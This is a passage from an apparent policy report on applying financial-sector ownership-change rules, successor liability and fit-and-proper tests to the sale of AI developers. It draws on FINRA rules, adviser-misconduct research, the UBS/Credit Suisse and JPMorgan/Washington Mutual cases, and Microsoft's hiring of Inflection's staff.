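The directive requires a bank to notify its supervisor before transferring at least 10 percent of its total assets or liabilities through a sale or other transaction. The threshold is 15 percent for transfers within a group. The supervisor appears to have no power to refuse the transfer. RegAlert's *Decision (EU) 2026/564 of the European Central Bank on delegation of powers* (2026) describes how the ECB lets its managers approve simple mergers, divisions and large stakes, and asset transfers are not on that list. The duty to notify also falls on the bank, so a buyer that is not a bank does not have to show that it is fit to own the assets or liabilities it is acquiring.

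Even so, this is the closest that the British or EU rules come to covering Birch's purchase of Alder's weights. An AI law could adopt a similar rule, but a threshold of 10 percent of assets could miss the most dangerous transfer Alder could make. A company's accounts may show a model it built itself at a small fraction of its real value, and giving Birch a copy removes nothing from Alder's balance sheet. A test based on the model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it would work better, and the regulator would need the power to refuse the transfer.

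## US brokerage firms: reviewing new owners and tracking people who move

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokerage firms under the SEC's oversight, lets the buyer of a brokerage close the deal before FINRA makes its decision, whereas British and EU regulators make a buyer wait. FINRA also has rules to deal with staff who move to another brokerage after it expels their firm, a problem that owner reviews miss. There is better evidence on this problem than on most reviews of owners, because researchers have followed brokers from job to job.

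### Closing before the decision

A brokerage must apply to FINRA when a deal would give one person or company 25 percent or more of the brokerage's equity, directly or through other companies. British and EU reviews start at 10 percent. Under FINRA's *1017. Application for Approval of Change in Ownership, Control, or Business Operations*, the brokerage must file at least 30 days before the change and name the new owners, their stakes and the source of their money. After those 30 days, the deal may close even if FINRA has not decided. Buying in small steps does not avoid the review, since the rule applies when a buyer's total first reaches 25 percent, according to FINRA's *Changes of Ownership or Control*.

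FINRA asks whether the brokerage would still meet Rule 1014's standards for new members, which cover areas such as capital, supervision and the ability to obey securities law. Under the rule, FINRA presumes that it should refuse if the record of the firm or its associates includes certain events, such as another regulator's adverse decision about a license, though the applicant can try to rebut this. If Alder were a brokerage, Birch's failed application would probably create this presumption.

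During the review, FINRA can place interim restrictions on the brokerage. It proposed giving up this power in 2018, in *Regulatory Notice 18-23*, but the rule still included it in November 2025. If FINRA refuses to approve the deal and any appeals fail, the brokerage normally has 60 days to reapply, undo the deal or give up its registration.

Unlike in Britain, FINRA's silence never counts as approval. If FINRA has not decided after 180 days, the applicant can only ask its board to order a decision. The buyer can take control in the meantime, but FINRA can still reverse the purchase.

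That is a reasonable trade-off for a brokerage, but not for an AI developer whose weights the buyer could copy. If Birch files on March 1, closes on March 31, and is refused at the end of August, it will have directed Alder for five months. An AI regulator could forbid copying during that time with an interim restriction, but it would have only 30 days to decide which restrictions it needed, and it would depend on compliance by an owner it had not yet cleared.

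FINRA is stricter about asset sales. A brokerage needs approval before it transfers a quarter or more of its assets, or any asset or business line whose revenue makes up a quarter or more of its earnings over 36 months. The earnings test would fix part of the problem with the EU's rule on asset transfers, because Alder's main model might have little value in the company's accounts but bring in most of its income. The test would not cover a model that Alder had not yet released, because that model would have no earnings.

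Penalties for ignoring the review can be small. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles FINRA Charges for Failing to Obtain Approvals on Ownership Structure* describes a brokerage that twice let one owner's stake pass 25 percent and applied for approval five years after the first change. The firm settled for a censure and a fine of about $15,000.

### Brokers who regroup

In 1996, regulators expelled Stratton Oakmont, the brokerage depicted in the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*. Many of its brokers moved to other firms, where their new coworkers soon began to commit similar frauds, according to *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015). The firms that hired them kept their own registrations and owners, so there was no change of control to review. The AI equivalent would be Birch's engineers taking jobs at Alder after the regulator closed Birch.

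To bar a broker from the industry, FINRA needs a case against that broker, and some people who worked at an expelled firm did nothing wrong. Its rules on former colleagues regrouping at another firm therefore put most of the burden on the firm that hires them.

The oldest of these rules is the taping rule, from 1998. A brokerage that employs too many people from "disciplined firms" must record its brokers' telephone calls with customers and potential customers, review the recordings, and report to FINRA. For a brokerage with 20 or more brokers, the limit is 20 percent of its brokers, according to Knopman Marks' *Taping Rule* (2014). A firm that exceeds the limit can avoid these duties by reducing the number of such brokers within 30 days. Joseph Stone Capital came under the rule for three years starting in September 2021, and FINRA later fined it $35,000 for deficient procedures, according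 to FX News Group's *FINRA fines Joseph Stone Capital for failing to comply with Taping Rule*.

The taping rule counts a firm as disciplined only if regulators expelled it or revoked its registration for breaking the rules on sales practices. So brokers from a firm that just paid a large fine, or that closed before FINRA could expel it, don't count toward the limit.

The restricted-firm rule, Rule 4111, is broader. It took effect in January 2022, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34*. Each year FINRA counts the disclosures on the records of a firm and its brokers to find firms with far more than others of similar size. It can require such a firm to accept conditions, such as putting cash or securities into a locked account, which helps ensure that customers who win claims against the firm get paid. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025) note in *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*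 that an industry blog thought being designated a restricted firm was so expensive that it amounted to expulsion. Because the rule counts brokers' misconduct wherever it happened, it can reach a group of brokers whose old firm closed quietly.

Rule 1017 itself also requires a brokerage to consult FINRA before it takes on a broker, manager or owner who has had a criminal conviction or plea in the past five years, or two or more "specified risk events", such as regulatory fines or customer settlements of at least $15,000. FINRA then decides whether the brokerage must file a full application and wait for approval. This requirement covers only individuals, so a company with Birch's record could buy a small stake without triggering it.

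### Leaving unpaid awards behind

Customers usually bring claims against brokerages in arbitration. A brokerage that expects to lose can move its business and its brokers to another firm, leaving the customer with an award against a company that has no money.

Since September 2020, a brokerage has had to consult FINRA before transferring any assets, however small, if it or one of its brokers has an unpaid award or settlement or certain pending claims. A firm must also consult FINRA before hiring a salesperson with this type of record. If an award is still unpaid when a brokerage applies for a change of ownership, the deal can't close until the brokerage shows that it can pay.

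This last exception is the best part of Rule 1017 for an AI law to borrow. FINRA generally lets a deal close early, but not when doing so could help someone avoid paying a debt. An AI regulator could similarly delay any sale by a developer with an unresolved safety investigation, even if it let other sales proceed quickly.

### How many advisers reoffend

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected the records of about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA from 2005 to 2015. They called them all financial advisers, though the group consists of brokers, some of whom are also investment advisers. They counted six of FINRA's 23 categories of disclosure as misconduct, including criminal convictions, regulatory penalties and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award.

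By this measure, 7.28 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and 0.6 percent added a new case in a typical year. Among currently registered advisers with a record, 27 percent had more than one case, compared with the roughly 2 percent expected if misconduct were random. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct in a given year. That estimate compares advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so it does not merely reflect that some firms sell riskier products. A settlement does not prove wrongdoing, since a firm may pay to end a weak complaint, but the pattern held when Egan and colleagues counted only clear dishonesty.

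Individual firms punished misconduct fairly severely. In the year after a new case, 48 percent of the advisers involved left their firm, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. But 44 percent of those who left found work at another FINRA firm within a year, not far below the 52 percent for advisers who left with no recent misconduct. About half of the advisers with a new case stayed at their firm, a fifth moved to a new one, and the rest left FINRA's register.

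The firms that hired them already tended to employ more people with records. Misconduct was also about 40 percent more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record, after adjusting for firm size and other differences. This is a correlation, and dishonest executives may choose to work at bad firms. Still, it gives some support to fit-and-proper tests, because a regulator can use an executive's past to help predict how the rest of the firm will behave.

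Honest advisers also tend to leave when misconduct at their firm rises. *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions* (Gelman and Shoham, 2026) studied American advisers from 2004 to 2019. When a firm's misconduct rate rose by about five cases per 100 advisers, those with clean records became roughly 2.5 percentage points more likely to leave the next year, relative to colleagues with misconduct records. On average, 17 percent of advisers left their firm each year. Those who left tended to choose firms with less misconduct. Gelman and Shoham attribute this mainly to fear for their reputations, since the effect was stronger when the misconduct happened nearby or made the news.

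If AI researchers behave similarly, a bad owner could change a developer without dismissing anyone. The people most worried about safety would leave first, and they could probably find other jobs easily. A regulator that approved the purchase because of Alder's staff should therefore check who still works there a year later.

### Does misconduct spread to new coworkers?

Dishonest people may seek each other out, so finding them in the same office does not show that they influence one another. Dimmock and colleagues dealt with this by studying 483 mergers between advisory firms from 1999 to 2011. The advisers in a merger did not choose their new coworkers, who differed between branches of the same firm.

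They give the example of two merging firms that both have branches in Boston and Chicago. When the firms merge, their branches in each city combine. If the buyer's Boston branch has a history of fraud and its Chicago branch does not, only the target's Boston advisers get dishonest coworkers. They compare the target's Boston and Chicago advisers, who came from the same firm and went through the same merger.

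Advisers who joined a branch with an above-average record of fraud were 38 percent more likely to commit fraud over the next three years. The absolute increase was small, since only 1.8 percent of advisers in the sample committed fraud in that period. When Dimmock and colleagues assigned advisers to branches at random 5,000 times, no assignment produced an effect even half as large. The result also held when they left out supervisors, which makes it less likely that lax managers were the cause.

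The study measured fraud using customer complaints that were neither withdrawn nor dismissed by arbitrators, so some of the increase could come from customers who became more suspicious after other complaints at the branch. Suspicion would not easily explain why the effect seemed stronger among advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, although the evidence for that difference was weaker.

The study also found weaker evidence that the larger branch influenced the smaller one more than the reverse. This matters for the argument that a careless buyer might improve by acquiring a careful company. Birch might learn from Alder's security team, but if Birch is several times Alder's size, Birch is more likely to influence Alder. Selling investments is very different from training models, so the 38 percent figure shouldn't be applied to AI developers. The study is still the most direct evidence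 here that a merger can spread bad conduct, and a reason to examine the buyer's whole workforce as well as its directors.

### Did FINRA's rules change behavior?

Honigsberg and colleagues tested the effect of the restricted-firm rule and the rule on hiring people with records. They identified 4,062 brokers in 2018, about 0.6 percent of the total, whose records would count as high-risk under the proposals. They then tested whether these brokers became more likely to leave FINRA's register than others at the same firm, in the same county and year. They measured from 2018, when FINRA proposed the first rule, because firms began dismissing brokers before either rule was final.

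The proposals increased departures only among high-risk brokers who also had a license to sell insurance. Their yearly chance of leaving rose by about 2 percentage points more than that of comparable colleagues. The abstract attributes thousands of departures to the proposals, which seems inconsistent with these numbers. An extra 2 points among 4,062 people is fewer than 100 departures a year. Even the much larger estimate for 2019 alone, 7.5 points, would mean about 300 at most.

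Honigsberg and colleagues found that 98 percent of the high-risk brokers who left after 2018 still had insurance licenses, and almost 15 percent had also returned to a FINRA firm. More than 90 percent of those in insurance could sell annuities, which often work much like investments. State insurance regulators generally supervise agents less closely than FINRA supervises brokers, and few let customers look up an agent's misconduct. FINRA barred one broker in 2008 over allegations that he had sent clients false account statements, but he still had five types of insurance license in Florida in 2022.

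Data from Texas suggest that these people did not become safer after moving to insurance. Insurance agents with a record of misconduct were about twelve times as likely as the average agent to face a new misconduct finding in a given year, although the chance was still only about 1 percent. The data cover insurance agents generally, not just former brokers, and former brokers with clean records did better than other agents.

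The study by Egan and colleagues covered only FINRA's register, so some of the advisers who appeared to leave the industry after misconduct were probably selling annuities.

The rules may still have been worth the effort because they kept some high-risk brokers out of brokerages, though Honigsberg and colleagues did not measure whether brokerage customers suffered less misconduct afterward. But the rules mainly affected people who could work elsewhere. The AI equivalent would be a law that made licensed developers reluctant to hire people from a sanctioned one, while a developer with an exemption, like Cedar, could hire them freely. A record of individual misconduct would need to cover people who move to exempt companies too.

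### Asking the clients

American investment advisers, who manage clients' money or advise them on it for a fee, have no equivalent of Rule 1017, and the SEC does not approve their buyers. Instead, section 205 of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires a registered adviser's contract to say that the adviser cannot assign it without the client's consent. The act counts the sale of a controlling block of the adviser's shares as an assignment. A client who objects can therefore refuse to become the new owner's client, but cannot stop the sale. A separate law automatically ends a mutual fund's contract with its adviser when the contract is assigned, and the fund's shareholders generally have to approve a new one.

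This approach needs almost no government staff, and it penalizes a bad reputation, because a buyer who frightens clients away is paying for a business that will shrink. Clients also tend to follow the person they trust. Research that Gelman and Shoham cite found that about 40 percent of client assets move with an adviser who changes firms.

Client consent is a weaker check than it sounds, because the SEC's staff have long allowed many advisers to treat a client's silence as consent, provided the client received notice and had time to object. Egan and colleagues found that misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary households and in counties with more elderly and less educated residents. These clients are the least likely to read the notice or look up the buyer's record.

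Relying on consent has a more basic problem when applied to AI. Consent protects investors because a bad adviser mostly harms its own clients, and they are the ones who decide. The case for licensing frontier AI rests on harms to others, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone build. The victims would have no contract with Alder and no say in its sale. Alder's customers might gladly accept Birch as its new owner if Birch promised lower prices or fewer restrictions on what the model will do.

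Customers have their own interests to protect. A hospital that has given Alder patient records should be able to leave and take its data with it before Birch gains access. An AI law could give customers that right in addition to the regulator's review of the buyer.

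## Credit Suisse and Washington Mutual: who answers for past violations after a sale

FINRA can hold up the sale of a brokerage that owes money to a customer. More often, courts and regulators decide after a sale closes whether the buyer must answer for what the company did. UBS rescued Credit Suisse in 2023 and kept paying for that bank's misconduct for years, while JPMorgan bought the business of Washington Mutual in a 2008 rescue without taking on billions of dollars in claims.

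### The general rule and its exceptions

A company keeps its liabilities when its shares are sold, and in a merger the surviving company takes them on. A buyer of assets normally takes on none of the seller's liabilities, but the Indiana Supreme Court listed four exceptions in *New Nello Operating Co., LLC v. CompressAir* (2021).

The simplest exception applies when the buyer agrees to accept a liability, either in the contract or by its conduct. The law firm Freshfields warns that conduct can count even if the contract disclaims the liability. Another exception is fraud, where the seller transfers its assets to escape its debts. According to the law firm Stradley Ronon, Pennsylvania has a fifth exception for a sale at an inadequate price that makes no provision for the seller's creditors.

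A de facto merger is an asset sale on paper that has the effect of a merger. Courts ask whether the seller's shareholders end up owning part of the buyer, whether the seller dissolves, whether the buyer takes on some of the seller's liabilities, and whether the business carries on as before. The mere continuation exception applies when the seller has in effect reincorporated itself, so that the old company is gone and the new one has the same shareholders and directors.

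*New Nello* shows how narrow the last two exceptions can be. Nello, a maker of cellphone towers, defaulted on a bank loan of more than $10 million. A private-equity firm bought the bank's claim for about $3.7 million, foreclosed, and put Nello's assets into a new company. The new company kept the business, the location, the senior managers and about 90 percent of the employees. It did not take on Nello's debt to CompressAir, which had installed piping in the factory. Two lower courts ordered it to pay anyway. The state supreme court reversed because none of Nello's shareholders owned any part of the new company. It reasoned that the de facto merger exception exists to stop owners from abandoning their creditors while carrying on the same business, but here a lender had forced the change.

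Under this test, Birch could buy Alder's model weights for cash, hire all of Alder's engineers, and avoid liability for the incident Alder failed to report. If Birch paid in its own shares and Alder then dissolved, a court might well find a de facto merger. The answer also depends on the state, since Texas has abolished the de facto merger and mere continuation exceptions by statute, while New York keeps all four exceptions, according to Business Law Today's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability*.

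### Substantial continuity

Federal courts use a broader test in labor and employment cases. Skadden (2013), another law firm, cites the U.S. Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Golden State Bottling*. The National Labor Relations Board had ordered the seller of a bottling business to rehire a worker with back pay, and the buyer knew about the order. The court let the board enforce the order against the buyer.

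Judge Richard Posner explained how the test works in *Teed v. Thomas & Betts Power Solutions, L.L.C.* (2013). Workers at a firm called Packard had sued for unpaid overtime. Packard's parent then defaulted on a $60 million loan that Packard had guaranteed, and Thomas & Betts bought Packard's assets at auction for about $22 million. The terms of sale expressly excluded the workers' claims. Thomas & Betts kept the name and most of the employees.

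Under the federal test, a court asks whether the buyer knew about the claim and whether the seller could have paid it before the sale or could pay it afterward. It also asks whether the buyer can pay and whether the operations and workforce have stayed largely the same. The buyer can be liable even if it shares no owners with the seller and disclaimed the liability. Posner thought the buyer should be liable unless there was a good reason to excuse it, such as not knowing about the claim. Thomas & Betts had to pay about $500,000.

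This test would fit AI deals better than the four exceptions do. It might even cover a license-and-hire deal, since Alder's staff and technology would be working for Birch. But Alder would still exist and would have Birch's payment, so a court might tell the regulator to pursue Alder instead of Birch.

But an AI regulator could not count on a court to apply the test. In a 2003 concurrence in *State of New York v. National Services Industries, Inc.*, a case about the cost of cleaning up pollution, Judge Pierre Leval explained that courts had developed such tests separately for each statute, sometimes following the agency that enforced it. Posner acknowledged the objection that judges who develop these tests are adding a remedy Congress never authorized. A legislature can avoid that objection by writing the test into the licensing law.

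### UBS takes over Credit Suisse

UBS completed its takeover of Credit Suisse on June 12, 2023, in a rescue that the Swiss government brokered. Credit Suisse's parent company merged into UBS's parent, while the bank, Credit Suisse AG, continued as a subsidiary. UBS therefore became the legal successor to the parent company and the owner of the bank. The bank merged into UBS in May 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

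The first large penalty came six weeks after the takeover. Credit Suisse had lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, an American investment firm, could not cover its losses on a few stocks. *Archegos* (2023), by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, found that Credit Suisse's position had reached $24 billion, more than half the group's equity, and that no one had told its executive board. The bank's employees had repeatedly raised Archegos's risk limits when the firm exceeded them.

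The Federal Reserve (2023) announced a fine of $268.5 million, and Britain's PRA imposed another of £87 million. The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* assessed its fine jointly on Credit Suisse and UBS "as the successor of Credit Suisse Group AG". Credit Suisse recorded the cost in its accounts for the second quarter, and UBS included it in its accounting for the purchase, according to FX News Group's *UBS resolves Credit Suisse regulatory matters related to Archegos*.

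UBS's shareholders therefore paid, but they had bought Credit Suisse for very little. Swissinfo reported that just before the takeover closed, UBS had set aside $4 billion for lawsuits connected with it, more than the 3 billion Swiss francs it paid for the whole bank. Credit Suisse's former shareholders arguably bore much of the expected cost through the low price, while UBS took the risk that the lawsuits would cost more than estimated.

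UBS also had to fix problems it inherited from Credit Suisse. The Federal Reserve's order covered Archegos and older weaknesses in Credit Suisse's American business, such as poor data and poor control of liquidity. UBS and its new subsidiaries had 120 days to submit plans for better oversight and for an office to manage the fixes, and they had to report progress every quarter. They also had to help the Federal Reserve investigate former employees.

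The order barred them from rehiring anyone who had taken part in the misconduct, been formally disciplined for it, and then left or been dismissed. The ban would not cover an employee who resigned before the disciplinary process began, so an AI regulator should base such a ban on participation alone.

FINMA (2023) said at the time of the merger that measures from its earlier cases against Credit Suisse would continue where it considered them necessary. FINMA cannot impose fines. In the Archegos case, it ordered UBS to apply its own limits on positions with individual clients throughout the merged group and, before certain employees received bonuses, to have a control function assess the risks they had taken. UBS already had the bonus rules, so that part of the order mainly prevented it from relaxing them. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended its own order on May 12, 2026, less than three years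 after issuing it.

### The American tax case

In 2014 Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in the United States to helping Americans evade taxes. It kept helping them afterward, according to the US Department of Justice's *Credit Suisse Services AG Admits to Conspiring with U.S. Taxpayers*. In May 2025 a services subsidiary pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that hid more than $4 billion in at least 475 offshore accounts between 2010 and 2021. The subsidiary also admitted that Credit Suisse had breached its 2014 plea agreement.

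UBS had by then absorbed the bank that held the accounts, but the subsidiary still existed and could plead guilty. It agreed to pay $510.6 million. The guilty plea accounted for $371.9 million of this, according to WealthBriefingAsia's *Credit Suisse Services To Pay $511 Million, Resolve Legacy US Cross-Border Case* (2025). The remaining amount, about $139 million, was part of a non-prosecution agreement over accounts in Singapore.

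UBS had discovered suspicious accounts in Singapore after the takeover, frozen some of them, and told the Justice Department. The settlement requires UBS to cooperate with continuing investigations and disclose anything more it finds about American accounts, and it does not protect individuals.

### A prosecution that ended with the merger

A Swiss court took a different view of criminal guilt. In December 2025 Swiss prosecutors charged UBS over money laundering connected with loans that Credit Suisse had made to state-owned companies in Mozambique in 2013 and 2014. They argued that the merger had made UBS responsible for Credit Suisse's failure to prevent the laundering.

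On April 8, 2026, a single judge of the Federal Criminal Court dismissed the case against UBS. Swiss law lists the types of organization that can be criminally liable, and the judge read the list as referring to legal entities, so carrying on Credit Suisse's business did not make UBS liable. Credit Suisse had ceased to exist when it left the commercial register. The judge also held that punishing UBS would violate the principle that criminal punishment requires personal guilt, because UBS had no influence over Credit Suisse's controls at the time of the loans.

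*Too big to jail*, published by the Swiss banking law center CDBF, praised the ruling and compared the merger to the death of a defendant. The comparison has a weakness, because a company's owners can choose a merger in order to avoid a fine. The judge noted that the government had driven this merger, which ruled out evasion. But most of the ruling's reasoning would also apply to a merger that two companies had planned in order to end a prosecution.

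The judge answered that prosecutors can ask for a block on changes to the commercial register, which would keep the company from disappearing. Schellenberg Wittmer's *No Transfer of Corporate Criminal Liability by Merger* (2026) advises them to do so in time. That works only if they know about the offense before the merger. An AI developer that had concealed a safety incident could merge before prosecutors knew to ask for a block.

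The ruling conflicts with a 2024 decision by the same court's appeals chamber, and it was not yet final when *Financial Crime 2026* (Taormina and Clavadetscher, 2026) described it. *Mozambique in Bellinzona* (Pycraft, 2026) could not establish the ruling's final status as of November 29. It also reported that a compliance officer had been acquitted at first instance and that the limitation period had expired in a related case from the Swiss finance ministry. American courts have generally let prosecutors charge the company that survives a merger. An AI law elsewhere should settle the point explicitly, most simply by imposing civil penalties that pass to the surviving company.

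### JPMorgan and Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual was the largest savings and loan association in the United States, with $188.3 billion in deposits in early 2008. It had sold home loans to investment trusts and promised to buy back any that did not match their description. When the housing market collapsed, so many loans went bad that these promises became very expensive. On September 25, 2008, regulators closed Washington Mutual and handed it to the FDIC, which sold it to JPMorgan the same day for $1.888 billion.

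Deutsche Bank, the trustee of 99 of the trusts, later sued over loans that Washington Mutual had failed to buy back. It put the claims at $6 billion to $10 billion. The FDIC said JPMorgan had taken them on, and JPMorgan said most of them had stayed with the FDIC. Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled on the dispute in *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2015).

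The dispute came from a few words that the FDIC's lawyers added two days before the sale. Their earlier draft had the buyer assume "all of the liabilities" of the failed bank. The new draft limited this to liabilities "reflected on the Books and Records", at their book value. Washington Mutual had recorded a reserve for buying back loans, but it was an estimate and much smaller than the eventual claims.

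JPMorgan's lawyers asked about the wording, and an FDIC lawyer told them it meant "booked liabilities". Another FDIC official, Jim Wigand, had intended all the buyback claims to pass to the buyer, but he told only his colleagues. The FDIC's posted answers to bidders' questions could be read as supporting his intention, but the FDIC warned that the contract would prevail over them. JPMorgan bid about a day after receiving the draft.

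Collyer applied the contract as written and gave no weight to an intention the FDIC had never communicated to bidders. JPMorgan was liable for the buyback claims only up to the amount on Washington Mutual's books. The FDIC remained liable for the rest as receiver, the role in which it winds up a failed bank and pays creditors from the bank's remaining assets.

One part of the decision went against JPMorgan. A Washington Mutual subsidiary was the seller for 44 of the 99 trusts, and JPMorgan had acquired the subsidiary's shares. The subsidiary therefore kept all its liabilities, whatever its books showed, as JPMorgan had recognized in an internal presentation in December 2008. Within a single deal, the subsidiary whose shares JPMorgan bought remained liable for its promises to investors, while liability for the same promises to the same type of investor mostly did not pass to JPMorgan with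 the assets it bought.

The FDIC had also promised to indemnify JPMorgan, meaning to cover its costs, if anyone sued the bank over liabilities it had not assumed. In its *Complaint* (2013), JPMorgan Chase demanded more than $1 billion under this promise. The parties settled in 2016. JPMorgan received $645 million from what remained of Washington Mutual and dropped its claims (Stempel, 2016, *JPMorgan ends WaMu disputes with FDIC, to receive $645 million*). Deutsche Bank got a recognized claim against the same funds, according to Mortgage Daily.

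The contract treated assets differently from liabilities, giving JPMorgan every asset "whether or not reflected on the books". On those terms, Birch would get Alder's model without liability for the incident, which Alder concealed and so never recorded in its accounts.

### Orders and people who leave

A regulator that has already found a violation can try to make its order bind whoever buys the business. The Federal Reserve's order on Archegos bound UBS, Credit Suisse and "their successors and assigns". If UBS had sold the American business while the order was in force, the Federal Reserve could have argued that the buyer now had to make the required repairs. *Golden State Bottling* supports that approach when the buyer knows about the order. But a buyer of a few assets could dispute that it is a successor, and the wording doesn't help with violations that nobody has discovered yet.

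Banking regulators can also pursue individuals after they leave. Under section 1818(i)(3) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, a banker's resignation or dismissal does not end the regulator's authority if it serves a notice within six years of the departure. The same applies if the person left because the bank closed. An Alder executive who left in March 2026 could face a fine or a ban from the industry under such a rule until March 2032. (A general five-year limit on civil penalties usually runs from the violation, so the time for a fine may expire sooner.)

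This power matters most after an asset sale or a bank failure, when the company has no money and the buyer owes nothing. It also applies to the people who made the decisions, whereas UBS's shareholders had no part in the Archegos losses. But the regulator has to prove a case against a particular person, which is often difficult when many people in a large organization handled the same problem. FINMA opened proceedings against one former Credit Suisse manager over Archegos.

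### Sparing buyers who report what they find

A buyer that discovers an old crime after the purchase has a reason to keep quiet if reporting it would only bring a penalty. In October 2023 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, announced a Justice Department policy to change that. A buyer that reports a crime at the acquired company within six months of closing can expect not to be prosecuted for it, provided the buyer also cooperates, fixes the problem within a year of closing, and gives up any profits from the crime. Prosecutors can extend the deadlines, but a buyer that finds a threat to national security or an imminent harm is expected to report it without waiting for the deadline.

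The policy covers only genuine deals between independent parties, so a company can't qualify by selling itself to an affiliate and then confessing. It also excludes misconduct that the department already knew about or that the law already required someone to disclose.

The last exclusion would be a problem for AI. Alder was legally required to report its incident, so if a licensing law copied the policy word for word, Birch would get no protection for reporting it in Alder's place, even though a regulator would want buyers to disclose such incidents. An AI version should protect a buyer that reports an incident the seller concealed. Six months is also too long to wait for a report if the incident was the theft of a model.

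UBS's experience in Singapore shows that disclosing past violations does not eliminate liability for them. UBS reported the accounts voluntarily, and its subsidiary still paid about $139 million. Monaco announced the policy after UBS had closed its deal, and the department did not mention the policy in its account of the settlement.

### Bad purchases and rescues

Strict successor liability deters bad purchases mainly through the price. Posner gave little weight to the complaint that it makes companies harder to sell, because a buyer who inherits a liability can pay less. UBS's purchase of Credit Suisse fits this account quite well, since Credit Suisse's legal problems were well known and the price was low enough to allow for them.

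The argument is weaker when the liability is larger than the business is worth, since the price cannot fall below zero unless someone pays the buyer to take the company. It also assumes that the buyer has time to estimate the liability, but Washington Mutual's bidders had about a day with the contract. The FDIC thought some bidders would not bid if they had to take all the liabilities, so it offered five versions of the deal that let them choose which to take.

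Posner also worried that workers at an insolvent company might file a flurry of weak lawsuits in the hope that a solvent buyer would have to pay, which could scare buyers off. The company might also sell its assets piecemeal, leaving no successor to sue. He considered the danger of piecemeal sales mostly theoretical, since most businesses are worth much more whole. But he accepted that a court might have good reason to excuse a buyer after an insolvency, because a buyer who expected to be liable would pay less, leaving less for lenders who had a prior claim.

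JPMorgan rescued Bear Stearns in 2008 and then paid heavily for what Bear Stearns had done. In 2015, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told shareholders that the bank would not do something like that again. Dimon had an interest in discouraging such penalties, but his threat is believable. A government that relies on healthy companies to rescue failing ones will probably find fewer willing to do it if it punishes the last rescuer.

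A sensible compromise would be to make buyers liable by default and let the regulator limit that liability in a rescue it has arranged. The FDIC did roughly this with Washington Mutual, though by careless drafting. Such an exception can leave claims largely unpaid, since the price JPMorgan paid would have covered less than a third of even the lower estimate of Deutsche Bank's claims. The exception should never cover individuals. An AI regulator would need to be particularly careful about who counts as a rescuer, because a developer that has run out of money may attract buyers that could not get a license themselves.

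### Harm too large to pay for

Posner called successor liability "a phantom" if the successor cannot pay. Even a rich buyer of an AI developer could be unable to pay. Suppose Alder's unreported incident was the theft of a model, and there is a 1 percent chance that the thieves will use it to cause $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. Birch can lose no more than its $5 billion in assets, so its expected loss is only $50 million. It will therefore ask for a discount of about $50 million, and Alder's owners will bear a twentieth of the expected cost of their poor security.

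If Birch keeps Alder as a separate subsidiary, as SpaceX did when it bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, its exposure may be even smaller. If Alder is worth $1 billion, Birch would normally lose no more than that, and its expected loss falls to $10 million. Compulsory insurance would help make up the difference, but only as far as insurers are willing to cover such a risk.

A penalty also cannot undo the theft. UBS could repair Credit Suisse's risk controls and repay money owed to the American government. Birch could improve Alder's security after the purchase, but someone else would still have the stolen copy.

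## Microsoft and Inflection, SpaceX and xAI: how AI companies have changed hands

AI companies have changed hands through several of the routes open to Birch, although none of the sellers needed a government license to train models. In 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at the AI developer Inflection but left the company in place. In early 2026 SpaceX bought all of xAI, which trains the Grok models. Meta bought Manus, a maker of AI agents, and the Chinese government then ordered the companies to undo the deal.

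### What Microsoft took from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022 to build a personal AI for consumers. Its chatbot, Pi, never gained many users. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman as chief executive of its Microsoft AI division, Simonyan as the division's chief scientist, and most of Inflection's staff. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives a detailed account in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024).

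Four agreements accompanied the job offers. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property, which left Inflection free to keep using and selling it. It made a second payment for a promise by Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring. It increased its existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. It also agreed to lend some of Inflection's former engineers back to the company for a transitional period. The CMA removed the sums from its published decision, but press reports put the total at about $650 million, nearly all of it for the license.

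Inflection appointed a new chief executive the same day the deal became public and turned to selling its models to businesses. In August it announced a cap on free use of Pi to save computing power.

A rule triggered only by share ownership would not have covered this deal. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection, but it did not need to buy more shares to get the team and the technology. Any government license to train would have stayed with Inflection.

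### When hiring a team counts as a merger

The CMA could review the deal because British merger law does not require a purchase of shares. A merger occurs when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and the Enterprise Act 2002 defines an enterprise as the activities of a business, or part of them. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that a company has not acquired an enterprise if it acquires only "bare assets", such as equipment or employees it could have found on the open market. It must gain something extra because the assets were already working together.

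Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. Each employee had decided individually whether to accept an offer, and the deal did not depend on how many accepted. Microsoft said it had bought the license so that the employees it hired could use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit. Inflection still owned Pi and could develop it however it liked. Microsoft added that it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and so had not wanted to buy the company.

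The CMA answered that AI products quickly become obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing them. The team is therefore the core of the business, and hiring it can count as a merger even if the buyer takes nothing else. Microsoft had also licensed the technology, so the team could continue its plans for consumer AI there. The CMA also pointed out that Inflection's new staff had needed help from the engineers who left, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's argument that it had only recruited some people on the labor market.

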